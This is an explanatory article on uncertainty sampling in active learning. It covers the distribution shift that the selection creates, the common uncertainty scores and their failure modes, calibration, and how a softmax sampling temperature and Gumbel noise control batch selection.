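# Uncertainty sampling in active learning: the distribution shift it creates and the temperature that controls it

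## Background: active learning and the data a model trains on

Active learning is a form of supervised machine learning in which a model's own predictions help decide which examples people label next. In supervised learning, a program learns from labelled examples to map an input, such as a photograph or a blood test, to a label. The usual way to get these examples is to draw inputs at random and pay someone to label them. Active learning instead spends the labelling budget on inputs where the model's predictions seem least certain, in the hope of reaching the same accuracy with fewer labels. As a result, the training set no longer resembles the data the model will be used on. How much this matters depends a lot on how strongly the selection favours uncertain examples.

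### Why labels are the scarce part

Inputs are usually easy to collect, but labelling them can take a lot of time and expertise. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that marking up recorded speech word by word took about ten times as long as the recording itself. Marking individual speech sounds took 400 times as long, or nearly seven hours of a trained linguist's time for one minute of audio. Marking the people, the organisations and the relations between them in a simple newswire story could take half an hour, and marking gene and disease names in biomedical text often required biologists with PhDs.

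Those are 2009 figures, and software now does much of the routine transcription. But a label is any answer that takes time or resources to get. Settles also describes a "robot scientist" that ran experiments on yeast, where the input was a mutant strain plus a mixture of chemicals and the label was whether the strain grew. Each label required materials and laboratory time.

Random labelling is especially wasteful when the interesting cases are rare. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, imagined a category that contains one text in 1,000 and supposed that 500 texts can be labelled. A random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing no member of the category and only about a 9% chance of containing more than one, so it usually has too few examples to train a useful classifier.

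### The loop

Most active learning starts from a pool, a large set of unlabelled examples that someone has already gathered. The procedure goes round like this:

1. People label a small seed set.
2. The model trains on everything labelled so far.
3. The model makes a prediction for every example left in the pool, and the program computes an uncertainty score from each prediction. For a yes-or-no classifier the simplest score is how close the predicted probability lies to 0.5.
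4. The program selects a batch from the pool, preferring high scores.
5. People label the batch, and it joins the training set.
6. The model retrains, and the loop returns to step 3 until the money runs out.

Lewis and Gale labeled 999 news headlines from a pool of 319,463. They started with three headlines that belonged to the target category, because without a few known members the early rounds would amount to a random search for a rare category. In each of the next 249 rounds, they selected four headlines to label, two with predicted probabilities just above 0.5 and two just below. Selecting from both sides of 0.5 also kept exact duplicates from filling the batch. They noted that one label per round would be ideal, but that larger batches make sense when scoring the pool takes a lot of computation.

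Step 4 can take the K highest-scoring examples, which is called top-K selection. It can also sample examples at random, giving higher-scoring ones a greater chance of selection. The sampling temperature, T, controls how much the score affects that chance. A low T comes close to top-K selection, and a high T comes close to a uniform draw.

In the stream setting, examples arrive one at a time, and the program either requests a label or discards the example for good. It may request labels for examples whose uncertainty score passes a threshold, or choose at random, with a higher probability for more uncertain examples. Settles suggests the stream setting for devices with little memory or processing power, though he found the pool setting much more common in applied papers. The effects of selection are also easier to correct afterwards with a stream, because each example has its own known chance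 of acceptance, whereas removing an example from a pool changes the probabilities for those that remain.

An older idea was to let the program generate its own inputs and ask a person to label them. Settles reports that when Baum and Lang tried this with handwritten characters in 1992, many of the generated images were meaningless hybrids that the annotators could not name. Sampling from a stream or pool avoids this problem because every query is a real example.

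### What training takes for granted

A loss function L compares a prediction with the true label and returns a penalty, small for a good prediction and large for a bad one. What one would like to make small is the average penalty over the whole population, meaning all the input–label pairs the model could encounter in use, each counted as often as it occurs. That average is the population risk of a model f:

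r(f) = E[ L(y, f(x)) ]

Here x is an input, y its label and E the average over the population. Nobody can compute r, because nobody has the whole population. So training uses a stand-in, the empirical risk, which is the average loss over N examples that one does have:

R(f) = (1/N) · Σ L(yₙ, f(xₙ))

*On Statistical Bias in Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) gives two conditions under which R estimates r well. The N examples must be independent draws from the population, and the choice of f must not depend on them. When both hold, R equals r on average and converges to it as N grows.

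Training always violates the second condition because it fits f to the same examples on which it measures R. This happens under random labelling too, and is why people keep a separate test set. Active learning also violates the first condition. The loop can average only over the M labelled examples, which it chose disproportionately from high-scoring examples. The M examples are also not independent, because each label changes the model, whose scores guide the next selection.

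### A small example of selection going wrong

Dasgupta and Hsu (2008), in *Hierarchical Sampling for Active Learning*, give an example in which the inputs are points on a line. The points fall into four groups that hold, from left to right, 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the population. The first group is negative and the second is positive. The third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half, and the fourth is positive. The model is a single threshold that predicts "negative" for points to its left and "positive" for points to its right.

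If the seed set is five random points, all five fall in the two big outer groups about 59% of the time. The first threshold then lands between them, in the third group, and the unlabelled point nearest to the threshold is always in that group too. The threshold settles at the midpoint of the third group, where it classifies that group correctly but misclassifies the whole second group, for an error of 5%. A threshold at the left edge of the second group would misclassify only the left half of the third group, for an error of 2.5%, but the loop never reaches it, even with unlimited labels.

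This happens because the training set doesn't match the population. The second and third groups are each 5% of the population, but after a few hundred rounds the third makes up nearly all of the training data and the second is absent. The worse threshold makes no mistakes on the labelled examples and the better one makes many, so the worse one has the lower average training loss. A uniform sample of 100 points would have missed the second group less than 1% of the time.

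This arrangement is deliberately unfavorable and relies on the strictest kind of selection, always taking the nearest point. But it shows that more labels may not fix the problem.

### Covariate shift

The selection shift is the difference between the selected examples and the pool. In active learning it is a covariate shift ("covariate" is the statistical term for an input), which means that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. In the example above, the group proportions in the training set are far from those in the population, but each point has the same label it would have in the population.

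This follows from when the selection happens. Write s = 1 if the loop selects an example. Bayes' rule gives

P(y | x, s = 1) = P(y | x) · P(s = 1 | x, y) / P(s = 1 | x)

The uncertainty score depends only on the input x and the current model. The candidate's label is unknown at selection, so it cannot affect the chance of selection, and P(s = 1 | x, y) equals P(s = 1 | x). The ratio of these two probabilities is therefore one, so selection changes only the distribution of inputs and leaves P(y | x) unchanged.

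The argument holds only if the choice of which examples to label uses no information about the label beyond what x contains. If a hospital picks scans for labelling partly by a doctor's referral note, but the model only gets the scan, the note may contain information about the diagnosis that the scan doesn't. In that case the fraction no longer cancels.

### Uncertain examples and hard examples

A model's uncertainty about an example differs from the example's difficulty. Uncertainty is a property of the prediction, so it can be computed before the example is labeled. An example is hard if the model's loss on it is high, and measuring that loss requires the label. Lewis and Gale noted that their method resembled the existing practice of training on misclassified examples, except that without labels they had to use the classifier itself to guess which examples those were.

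Uncertainty is a poor guide to loss when the model is confidently wrong. The usual loss for classifiers is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the true label. A 50–50 prediction has a loss of 0.69 whichever label is true, while a 99% prediction for the wrong class has a loss of 4.6. So the examples with the highest loss have low uncertainty scores, and a loop that prefers high scores will tend to skip them. Dasgupta and Hsu's second group is an example.

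Whether examples are selected by uncertainty or by loss also determines the type of distribution shift. Suppose annotators label a certain type of blurry photograph "cat" 90% of the time and "dog" 10% of the time, and a model correctly predicts 90% cat. Selecting by uncertainty may take many or few of these photographs, but about 90% of those it takes will still be labeled "cat". Selecting by loss, which requires the labels, picks out the ones labeled "dog", and a model trained on them will learn that such photographs show dogs. Selecting by loss therefore changes the distribution of labels given the input, so the resulting shift is not covariate shift.

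### An early argument that the bias does not matter

Researchers noticed the bias from selective sampling before Lewis and Gale named uncertainty sampling in a 1994 paper. In *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, MacKay (1992) worked out how a Bayesian learner should choose its measurements. According to Farquhar and colleagues, he noted the bias but dismissed it.

His reason was the likelihood principle. In the words of Farquhar (2022), in *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, it holds that, given a statistical model, "the likelihood is a complete summary of the evidence", however one came by the data. The algebra behind this is short. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior distribution over the model's parameters θ and updates it on the data:

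P(θ | data) ∝ P(θ) · Π P(yₙ | xₙ, θ) · Π q(xₙ | earlier data)

The last product is the probability that the selection rule picked those inputs. It does not contain θ, so it is a constant that cancels in normalisation. Two researchers with the same labelled examples should therefore reach the same conclusions, even if one chose the inputs carefully and the other chose them at random.

The algebra is correct, but the argument faces two objections. One is that the principle is controversial, since there seem to be cases where how someone gathered the data should affect what they infer. The more damaging one is that the argument is made "given a statistical model", and that model must be well-specified, meaning that the true relation between input and label is among the candidates it can represent. MacKay wrote in his abstract that all his selection criteria assume a correct hypothesis space,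 and that this "may prove to be their main weakness".

Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, illustrate the difference with a curve, y = x² plus noise. Someone who fits y = βx² will get β = 1 with enough data from any stretch of the x-axis. Someone who fits a straight line y = βx cannot match the curve over any stretch, and the slope they get depends on which inputs they sampled. Suppose x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best line for that whole range has a slope of 0.75. Data from the lower half alone give a slope of 0.375, and over the full range that line's squared error, leaving the noise aside, is nearly five times that of the best one. The posterior distribution is faithful to the data in both cases, but it concentrates on the line that best fits the selected inputs, which may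 not be the best line for the full range. Dasgupta and Hsu's threshold model has the same problem, since no single threshold labels all four groups correctly.

Most people ignored this reply, even though practically every model is wrong to some degree. Farquhar and colleagues looked at the 15 most-cited peer-reviewed papers that apply neural networks to image data and cite a well-known 2017 method for active learning on images. Two mentioned the bias, and neither did anything about it. It is unclear whether this was negligence or good judgment, because a neural network, unlike a straight line, can fit nearly anything.

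### What a practitioner has to decide

Anyone building an active learning loop first has to choose an uncertainty score, and different formulas favour different examples. They then have to convert the scores into selection probabilities, using the temperature T. Once labels begin to arrive, they need to know how far the training set has drifted from the pool, and what the model in effect minimises if it trains on the selected examples as though they were a random sample. They also have to decide whether to reweight the examples to undo the drift, and what value of T gives enough hard cases without making training unstable. A similar choice arises when a language model learns by reinforcement and someone has to decide how difficult its practice problems should be. Finally, they need to check whether active learning beat spending the same budget on labels for randomly chosen examples.

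## Scoring the pool: what uncertainty scores pick out

With two classes, it hardly matters which uncertainty score is used, because the common formulas all rank examples with predicted probabilities nearest 0.5 highest. With three or more classes, they can rank the same pair of examples in opposite orders. They also differ in how they treat examples that stay unpredictable no matter how many labels are collected, and this second difference has caused more trouble in experiments.

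### Four scores

Sort the model's probabilities for one example from highest to lowest and call them p₁, p₂ and so on. Three of the common scores need nothing else:

- Least confidence is 1 − p₁, the probability that the model's best guess is wrong by its own estimate.
- Margin is p₁ − p₂, the gap between the two likeliest classes. A small gap means high uncertainty, so the program takes the smallest margins.
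- Entropy is −Σ p · log p over all the classes. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has the same share.

Here are the three scores for two predictions over three classes, using natural logarithms:

| Prediction | Probabilities | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.49, 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| B | 0.45, 0.30, 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.07 |

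B is more uncertain by least confidence and by entropy, but A is more uncertain by margin. In A the model has practically ruled out one class and is stuck between the other two, while in B it has little idea which class is right. If B were 0.52, 0.24, 0.24, its least-confidence score would drop to 0.48, below A's, but its entropy would be 1.03, still well above A's.

Entropy is least intuitive as an uncertainty score when there are many classes, because the unlikely classes can together add a lot to it. If a model with 1,000 classes gives 90% to one class and spreads the other 10% evenly over the rest, its prediction has an entropy of 1.02 nats. An even split between two classes has an entropy of only 0.69 nats, so ranking by entropy would put the 90% prediction first.

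The fourth score, BALD (short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement), requires several predictions for each example. A Bayesian model has a probability distribution over its parameters, and each plausible setting of the parameters gives its own prediction. BALD is the mutual information between the label and the parameters, which is how much one would expect to learn about the parameters from seeing the label. Kirsch, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Batch Acquisition for Deep Active Learning*, write it as

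BALD(x) = H[average prediction] − average of H[each prediction]

where H is entropy. An ordinary neural network has only one setting of its parameters, so people usually approximate the distribution with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network each time it makes a prediction. Kirsch and colleagues used 20 such predictions per image.

Suppose half of the parameter settings give a photograph a 99% chance of being a cat and the other half a 99% chance of being a dog. The average prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.69, but each separate prediction has an entropy of only 0.06, so BALD, the difference, is about 0.64. If every setting gives a second photograph 50–50, its entropy score is also 0.69, but so is the entropy of each separate prediction, and BALD is zero.

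### Noise and missing knowledge

A label for the photograph that splits the parameter settings would show which half is wrong. The model would learn very little from a label for the other photograph, since every setting predicts a toss-up. The first kind of uncertainty is called epistemic. It comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can remove it. The second kind, aleatoric uncertainty, is randomness in the outcome itself. The entropy of the average prediction contains both. The second term of BALD estimates the aleatoric part, and subtracting it is meant to leave the epistemic part.

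Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe what is left in terms of regret, which is a predictor's expected loss at an input minus that of the best possible predictor. If θ were the true parameters and the loss were the logarithmic one, the regret at x would be

Σ P(y | x, θ) · log[ P(y | x, θ) / P(y | x, data) ]

summed over the labels y. Averaging this over all the values of θ that the data leave plausible gives the BALD formula. So BALD is the model's own estimate of how much of its loss at x it could still get rid of.

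*Synbols* (Lacoste, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the subtraction can matter. The paper introduces a program that generates small images of written characters in over a thousand fonts. In one dataset, 10% of the images had no character, so nothing in them could reveal the label. Entropy sampling drew 68% of its queries from these images, and BALD drew 4%. After a tenth of the pool was labelled, the test loss was 2.02 with entropy, 1.32 with random selection and 1.24 with BALD. On a clean version of the same data, entropy and BALD tied at 0.85 and random selection came last at 0.98, so testing only on clean data would have given no reason to prefer BALD to entropy.

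In 2021, Kirsch and colleagues ran a similar test, "Missing Synbols", on images in which shapes randomly covered the character. Entropy sampling again favoured the images with hidden characters and performed poorly, while BALD did well. Adding randomness to the selection largely fixed entropy sampling's poor performance.

This happens only when the noise is concentrated in certain inputs. Lacoste and colleagues also assigned random labels to 10% of the images regardless of what they showed, and entropy then did as well as BALD. Noise of that kind affects every example about equally, so it hardly changes the ranking.

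BALD can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty only as well as dropout, or whatever else one uses, approximates the distribution over parameters. Paplhám and colleagues cite a 2024 benchmark in which estimates of the two had a rank correlation of at least 0.78. The people who ran the benchmark took this as a sign that both estimates were measuring the same thing, but Paplhám and colleagues point out that the true quantities may also be correlated, for instance when a model makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous inputs.

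A more basic problem is that BALD concerns the loss at one input, while active learning is supposed to reduce the loss everywhere. The ideal score for choosing a single label is the expected drop in error over the whole population after retraining with that label. An example that resembles nothing else can have a high BALD score even though its label would not help with other inputs. Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on datasets where several people had labelled each input. The methods that best identified regret were often not the ones that did best in active learning, and these rankings were stable across random seeds.

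Removing the aleatoric part may not always be right either. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) reports an active learning experiment on data from the Chinese app WeChat that varied the weight of aleatoric uncertainty in the score. For users with little history, giving it some weight consistently improved calibration and likelihood compared with using epistemic uncertainty alone.

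### Outliers at the top of the ranking

Images with no character in them are an extreme case, but odd examples can also fill the top of an uncertainty ranking in ordinary data. Gonsior, Magino and colleagues (2022) noticed this in *To Softmax, or Not to Softmax* while studying a different problem. Most classifiers use the softmax function to turn their raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Training raises the output for the correct class but isn't designed to make these probabilities accurate, so they suspected that softmax was giving active learning bad scores. They tested eight alternatives with least-confidence sampling, including dropout, ensembles of five models and several ways of softening overconfident predictions.

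The models were BERT and RoBERTa, language models that are very small by today's standards (110 and 125 million parameters). Two of the seven text datasets had more than two classes. These were AG's News, with 120,000 training texts on four subjects, and TREC-6, with 5,452 questions of six types. The other five had two classes and between 6,920 and 25,000 texts, and the task was mostly to tell whether a review was positive or negative. Each run started with 25 labels and added 25 more in each of 20 rounds. Every run was repeated ten times, and the comparison used the average accuracy over the last five rounds.

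None of the alternatives beat plain softmax on both models. The ensembles did far worse than the other methods, which differed only marginally. Gonsior and colleagues concluded that most of the methods were "too good at identifying the true most uncertain samples", which were outliers, and that labelling only outliers gave worse results than random selection. So they tried uncertainty clipping, which means ignoring the most uncertain 5% of the pool in every round and labelling the examples just below. This improved the average accuracy of every method except the ensembles and entropy, most of all on AG's News and TREC-6.

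The size of the pool helps to explain this. A batch of 25 from AG's News is the top 0.02% of the ranking, so it contains only extreme cases. Clipping skips the top 6,000 or so texts and takes the next 25, which are still among the most uncertain in the pool.

The evidence that the skipped texts were outliers is indirect. The methods' selections overlapped more before clipping than after it, as expected if the methods had all been picking from a common set of outliers. But the selected texts overlapped little with those that a model trained on all the data still got wrong, which should include any texts that are impossible to learn. The 5% figure also came from tuning, which someone starting with 25 labels cannot do. Clipping made entropy sampling perform much worse, and it isn't clear why.

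More recent work on a very different task, transcribing scanned sheet music, supports skipping the most uncertain examples. In *Sample-efficient end-to-end Optical Music Recognition through Active Learning*, Ayllon, Castellanos and Ríos-Vila (2026) started from models pretrained on synthetic scores and then labelled between 10 and 100 real images, ranked by the average probability of the predicted symbols. Taking the most uncertain images did about as well as random selection, or worse. The best results came from images near the mean or third quartile of uncertainty for single staves, and from images near the first quartile, about which the model was already fairly sure, for full pages. The best level of uncertainty to sample therefore seems to depend on the task. The study ran only one round of selection and used one training seed, so the exact order of the methods may not hold up.

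They also ranked the images by the model's true error, which requires already having the labels. With budgets of 10 to 50 labels, choosing the images with the highest true error led to a final symbol error rate 7 to 10 percentage points higher than choosing the most uncertain ones.

In *Smart Cuts*, Lan, Menzies and Xu (2025) tried to keep hard examples out of the batch. They trained CodeBERT, a small language model for code, on labelled functions to detect security vulnerabilities, and recorded the probability it gave to the correct label after each pass through the data. They called an example hard to learn if that probability averaged below 0.3 and had a standard deviation below 0.4, meaning that the model kept getting it wrong.

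In half of the Big-Vul dataset, they found 207 such examples. Removing them raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.485 to 0.588, but removing 207 random examples also raised it, to 0.536. It is hard to see why deleting random data should help, so about half of the gain may just reflect an unlucky baseline run. The 207 examples also came from the cut-off point in training that worked best of the several they tried.

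They then used these examples to filter the other half of the dataset. In each of ten rounds, they selected 125 functions using an uncertainty score called DeepGini, discarded the 25 that most resembled the hard examples, and labelled the rest. This raised the average F1 score by 8% over DeepGini alone. When they chose the candidates by clustering instead, the gain was 33%. Across all their experiments, the standard deviation of the results fell from 0.048 to 0.041 for DeepGini and from 0.069 to 0.033 for clustering. On other models and datasets, the filter beat ordinary active learning by a statistically significant amount in four of eight comparisons.

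The filter's main drawback is that it needs labels. Finding the 207 examples required training on roughly 10,000 labelled functions, whereas the active learning loop ended with only 1,500. The method therefore makes much more sense for someone who already has a large labelled set of similar data than for someone starting from nothing. Some of the hard examples may also have been mislabelled. About 79% were labelled "not vulnerable", although the training set was evenly split, and dataset builders treat code as safe if nobody has reported a problem with it.

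### Calibration

All four scores depend on the model's predicted probabilities, which a biased initial training set may distort (*Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, 2026). A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, 80% of the images it gives an 80% chance of being a cat should be cats. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Neural networks are often overconfident, meaning their confidence is higher than their accuracy.

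Poor calibration doesn't always lead to poor selection. Top-K selection uses only the order of the scores, so if a model inflates all its confidences in the same way, the batch stays the same. Selection suffers when some examples are more miscalibrated than others. Bui, Maifeld-Carucci and Liu (2025), in *Calibrated Uncertainty Sampling for Active Learning*, demonstrated this on images of handwritten digits by scaling the model's raw outputs by a random amount for each image. Least confidence then gave lower accuracy than their method, which looks for miscalibrated examples first.

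Their method estimates the calibration error of each unlabelled example in the pool. It finds labelled examples with similar predicted probabilities and checks how often each class was correct among them, giving closer matches more weight. The estimated error is the difference between those frequencies and the model's prediction. The method selects the examples with the largest estimated errors and uses least confidence to break ties. Calibration error decides most of the choices in early rounds, and least confidence decides more of them in later rounds, as the errors become smaller and more even.

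Bui and colleagues ran ten random seeds on each dataset. The table gives the accuracy at the end of labelling, with the expected calibration error in brackets:

| Dataset | Random | Least confidence | Margin | BALD | Calibrated uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 93.2% (0.058) | 95.5% (0.033) | 95.1% (0.038) | 95.5% (0.031) | 95.9% (0.030) |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 87.6% (0.103) | 89.5% (0.087) | 89.4% (0.089) | 88.9% (0.092) | 90.1% (0.081) |
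| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 77.9% (0.200) | 79.6% (0.188) | 79.5% (0.190) | 80.8% (0.175) | 81.9% (0.165) |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 63.8% (0.287) | 66.1% (0.278) | 66.0% (0.276) | 65.9% (0.272) | 67.0% (0.261) |

The gains are consistent but small, mostly about one point over the next best score in the table. The models were also still badly calibrated, with confidence off by 26 points on average on CIFAR-10.

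Bui and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true value under covariate shift as the number of labels grows. Early in the process, the estimate may understate the model's overconfidence, because the labelled examples are also the model's training data and a network usually looks better calibrated on data it has trained on than on new data.

A simpler option is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a constant before the softmax. This constant is separate from the sampling temperature T, which acts on the scores. Fitting the constant requires labelled data that the model has not trained on. When Bui and colleagues set aside 20% of the labels for this, accuracy fell significantly and calibration was worse than with their own method.

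Calibration can also fail to carry over to new kinds of data. In *When Active Learning Fails*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of materials, such as the energy released when a compound forms. They excluded every compound containing fluorine from the training data and used those compounds as the pool and the test set, then did the same with iron. Their uncertainty score was the spread of predictions across an ensemble of models, calibrated on held-out compounds similar to the training data.

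The fluorine-free model had an average error of 0.036 electronvolts per atom on familiar compounds and 1.09 on fluorine compounds, about 30 times as much. Random selection matched or beat choosing the most uncertain compounds until about 20% of the fluorine pool was in the training set, or about 50% with one way of building the ensemble. Calibrating the scores didn't help. One of the two calibration methods only rescaled them, so it was unlikely to change the ranking of compounds. Iron was a milder case, with an error of 0.064, and the best uncertainty scores beat random selection there by a small amount, within the margin of error. Random forests and boosted trees, which are much simpler models, did no better with uncertainty selection on this task.

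A likely reason is that every model in the ensemble had learned from the same fluorine-free data. They could all make the same mistake, and the spread of their predictions would then be small where the error was large. Rescaling the spread cannot add information it lacks. In Bui and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the seed set, pool and test set all came from the same source.

The same limit applies to the blank images in the Synbols test. Lacoste and colleagues calibrated the entropy scores using a fully labelled validation set, but the test loss barely changed (2.06 compared with 2.02). A perfectly calibrated model should be very uncertain about an image with no character in it, so entropy sampling will still select it.

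### Checks before using a score

The easiest check is to read the 50 or so highest-ranked examples next to 50 random ones. With the entropy scores on Synbols, this would have revealed the blank images immediately. If an expert can't label the top examples with confidence, the labeling budget is probably better spent further down the ranking. Their labels may also be unreliable, since the most uncertain examples may be the hardest to label correctly, as Uy (2026) notes in *Hard Cases, Bad Labels*. It also helps to look for near-duplicates and for corrupted files, which one can delete from the pool.

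Measuring calibration requires a small random sample of the pool, labeled by people and never used for training. Labels from the active learning loop are unsuitable because those examples were selected by score and the model has trained on them. With 100 examples and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, so only large calibration errors will be detectable. For top-K selection, it is more useful to sort this sample by score and check that accuracy falls as uncertainty rises. If the pool contains a type of example that the seed set lacks, like the fluorine compounds, that type needs its own sample.

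The last check is to retrain the model on the same labels with a different random seed, score the pool again, and count how many examples appear in both top-K lists. Two unrelated rankings of 10,000 examples would share about one example in their top 100. If the overlap is not much higher than chance, the ranking mostly reflects the network's random starting point.

Scores tend to be least stable at the start. Kirsch and colleagues trained a model on 20 handwritten digits, reaching 73% accuracy, and tracked its BALD ranking as they added labels one at a time. After about 50 more labels, the ranking of the examples that began in the top 1% was negatively correlated with their original ranking, because the model had seen similar ones. Once the model had 120 labels and 93% accuracy, choosing the next 50 examples from a single set of scores worked as well as rescoring the pool after every label.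 If two seeds give very different early rankings, one option is to label a random batch first and then repeat the comparison.

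## Turning scores into selection probabilities: the softmax temperature

Top-K selection with K = 100 labels the 100th-ranked example and leaves out the 101st, even if their scores differ only in the third decimal and another random seed would have swapped them. Sampling with a temperature T replaces this sharp cut-off with a gradual one.

### The softmax rule

Take a pool of N examples with uncertainty scores s₁ to s_N. The usual rule selects example i with probability

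q(i) = exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole pool. This is the softmax function that classifiers apply to their outputs, except that here it spreads probability over examples instead of classes.

The ratio between two examples' probabilities is exp((s_i − s_j) / T), so it depends only on the gap between their scores, measured in units of T. An example whose score is higher by T is about 2.7 times as likely to be selected, and one whose score is higher by 2T is about 7.4 times as likely. As T goes to zero, these ratios grow without limit, the probability concentrates on the highest-scoring example, and drawing a batch becomes top-K selection. As T grows, the ratios approach one and every example's probability approaches 1/N, which is uniform random selection.

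Many other formulas would also favour high scores. One argument for this one is that, among all possible ways of spreading probability over the pool, it maximises

Σ q(i) · s_i − T · KL(q ‖ u)

The first term is the average score of a selected example. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between q and the uniform distribution u, Σ q(i) · log(N · q(i)), which measures how far the selection departs from a uniform draw. The divergence is zero when q is uniform and reaches log N when a single example has all the probability.

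The proof takes one line of algebra. Write q_T for the softmax distribution. For any q at all, the expression above equals

T · log[ (1/N) · Σ exp(s_j / T) ] − T · KL(q ‖ q_T)

The first part does not depend on q. The second is never positive and is zero only when q = q_T, so the softmax is the unique maximizer.

T therefore sets how much the average score must rise to justify each additional nat of KL divergence from the pool (a nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural). At T = 0.1, the average score must rise by at least 0.1 for each additional nat. Someone who expects the shift to hurt the model should choose a high T. The formula can't determine the right T, because the KL divergence doesn't distinguish departures from the pool that harm the model from those that don't.

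Some papers report the coldness, β = 1/T, and a few of them call it "temperature", which reverses the scale. Kirsch and colleagues label some charts as temperature ablations but plot values of β, so the setting marked 8 is T = 0.125, among the most selective they tried. The safest way to tell which one a paper uses is to check whether it multiplies the score by the number (β) or divides by it (T).

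### A pool of 1,000 examples

Suppose a pool for a yes-or-no task holds 900 easy examples with a score of 0.1, 90 medium ones with a score of 0.5 and 10 hard ones with a score of 0.69. If the score is entropy, the model gives its preferred answer a probability of about 98% on the easy examples, 80% on the medium ones and just over 50% on the hard ones. The name "hard" is loose because the loss isn't known yet, but for a well-calibrated model the entropy equals the expected loss, so the names are accurate on average.

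The table shows how the first draw from this pool depends on T:

| T | Easy | Medium | Hard | Average score | KL from uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large (uniform) | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 52% | 39% | 0.54 | 2.10 |
| Close to 0 (top-K) | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.69 | 4.61 |

At T = 0.2, a hard example is 19 times as likely to be drawn as an easy one, but the easy group still gets half of the draws because it is 90 times as large as the hard group. Even at T = 0.1, the medium group gets more draws than the hard group.

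In the last two columns, lowering T from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the average score by 0.22 and adds 1.59 nats of distribution shift. That is a gain of 0.14 per nat, which lies between the two temperatures, as expected. Going from there to the top of the ranking adds another 2.50 nats but raises the average score by only 0.15, or 0.06 per nat.

The shares also depend on the size of the pool. With 8,100 more easy examples, the first-draw shares at T = 0.1 become 51%, 28% and 21%. The selection is much milder, even though the model and temperature are the same. A temperature that worked well on a small, curated pool may therefore have little effect on a large one full of routine data.

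### T has the units of the score

Multiplying every score by a constant has the same effect as dividing T by that constant. Entropy in bits is 1.44 times entropy in nats, so a program that computes the scores in bits and keeps T = 0.2 will draw 28% easy, 50% medium and 22% hard examples instead of 51%, 38% and 11%. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. The sign does matter, so a program that ranks by margin has to use the negative of the margin as the score.

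The number of classes has a similar effect. Entropy and BALD both lie between zero and log C, where C is the number of classes, so at T = 1 no example can be more than C times as likely to be selected as any other. With two classes the preference is weak, and T = 1 on the pool above gives 86% easy, 13% medium and 2% hard examples. With 1,000 classes, the same temperature can make one example up to 1,000 times as likely to be selected as another.

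The effective temperature also drifts during a run. If the model improves and every score in the pool halves, a fixed T = 0.1 gives the same selection probabilities that T = 0.2 gave before. Dividing the scores by their standard deviation in each round would stop this drift. It would also keep the preference for high-scoring examples strong late in the run, when most scores are low and the differences between them may be mostly noise.

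### Drawing a batch

Labelling the same example twice is usually a waste, so each example drawn leaves the pool and the others share its probability. In the pool above, the hard group soon runs out. These are the average shares at T = 0.1 for batches of different sizes:

| Batch size | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 52% | 39% |
| 10 | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| 50 | 15% | 66% | 19% |
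| 200 | 50% | 45% | 5% |

A batch of 200 contains all ten hard examples and nearly all of the medium ones, and the other half is easy examples. Lowering T can barely change this, because even top-K selection would have to take 100 easy examples. So the first-draw probabilities describe a batch well only when the batch is small compared with the favoured groups.

Drawing the examples one by one and recomputing the probabilities each time would work, but there is a quicker way:

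1. Divide every score by T.
2. For each example, draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and add −log(−log u) to the result. This is standard Gumbel noise, named after a statistician who studied extreme values.
3. Take the K highest totals.

*ExpBoN* (2026), a paper on choosing among a language model's candidate answers, includes a short proof that the highest total is a draw from the softmax. Write a_i = s_i / T. The chance that a Gumbel variable falls below g is exp(−e^(−g)). Multiplying the density of example i's total at a value t by the chance that all the other totals are below t gives

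e^(a_i) · e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t) · S), where S = Σ e^(a_j)

Integrating over t leaves e^(a_i) / S, which is the softmax probability. With the same noise, the example with the second-highest total is a softmax draw from the pool without the first example, the third is a draw from the pool without the first two, and so on. Kirsch and colleagues take this extension from a 2019 theorem by Kool and colleagues.

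The example pool shows why it works. At T = 0.1, the scaled scores are 1 for easy examples, 5 for medium ones and 6.9 for hard ones. The largest of n Gumbel noises averages about log n + 0.58, so the highest score after adding noise is typically 8.4 among the easy examples, 10.1 among the medium ones and 9.8 among the hard ones. The hard examples have well above the medium group's scaled score, but the medium group has more examples, so its largest noise tends to be larger.

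Because the list is ordered, labelling can stop early. The first 30 examples of a batch of 100 are the same ones a batch of 30 would have contained. The method needs only one pass over the pool, so it takes little longer than sorting the scores.

### Power and soft-rank selection

Kirsch and colleagues compared three rules, all of which add Gumbel noise and take the top K. They differ in what receives the noise:

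- Softmax selection adds it to the score, which gives probabilities proportional to exp(s / T).
- Power selection adds it to the logarithm of the score, which gives probabilities proportional to s^(1/T). The score cannot be negative, and an example with a score of zero is never selected.
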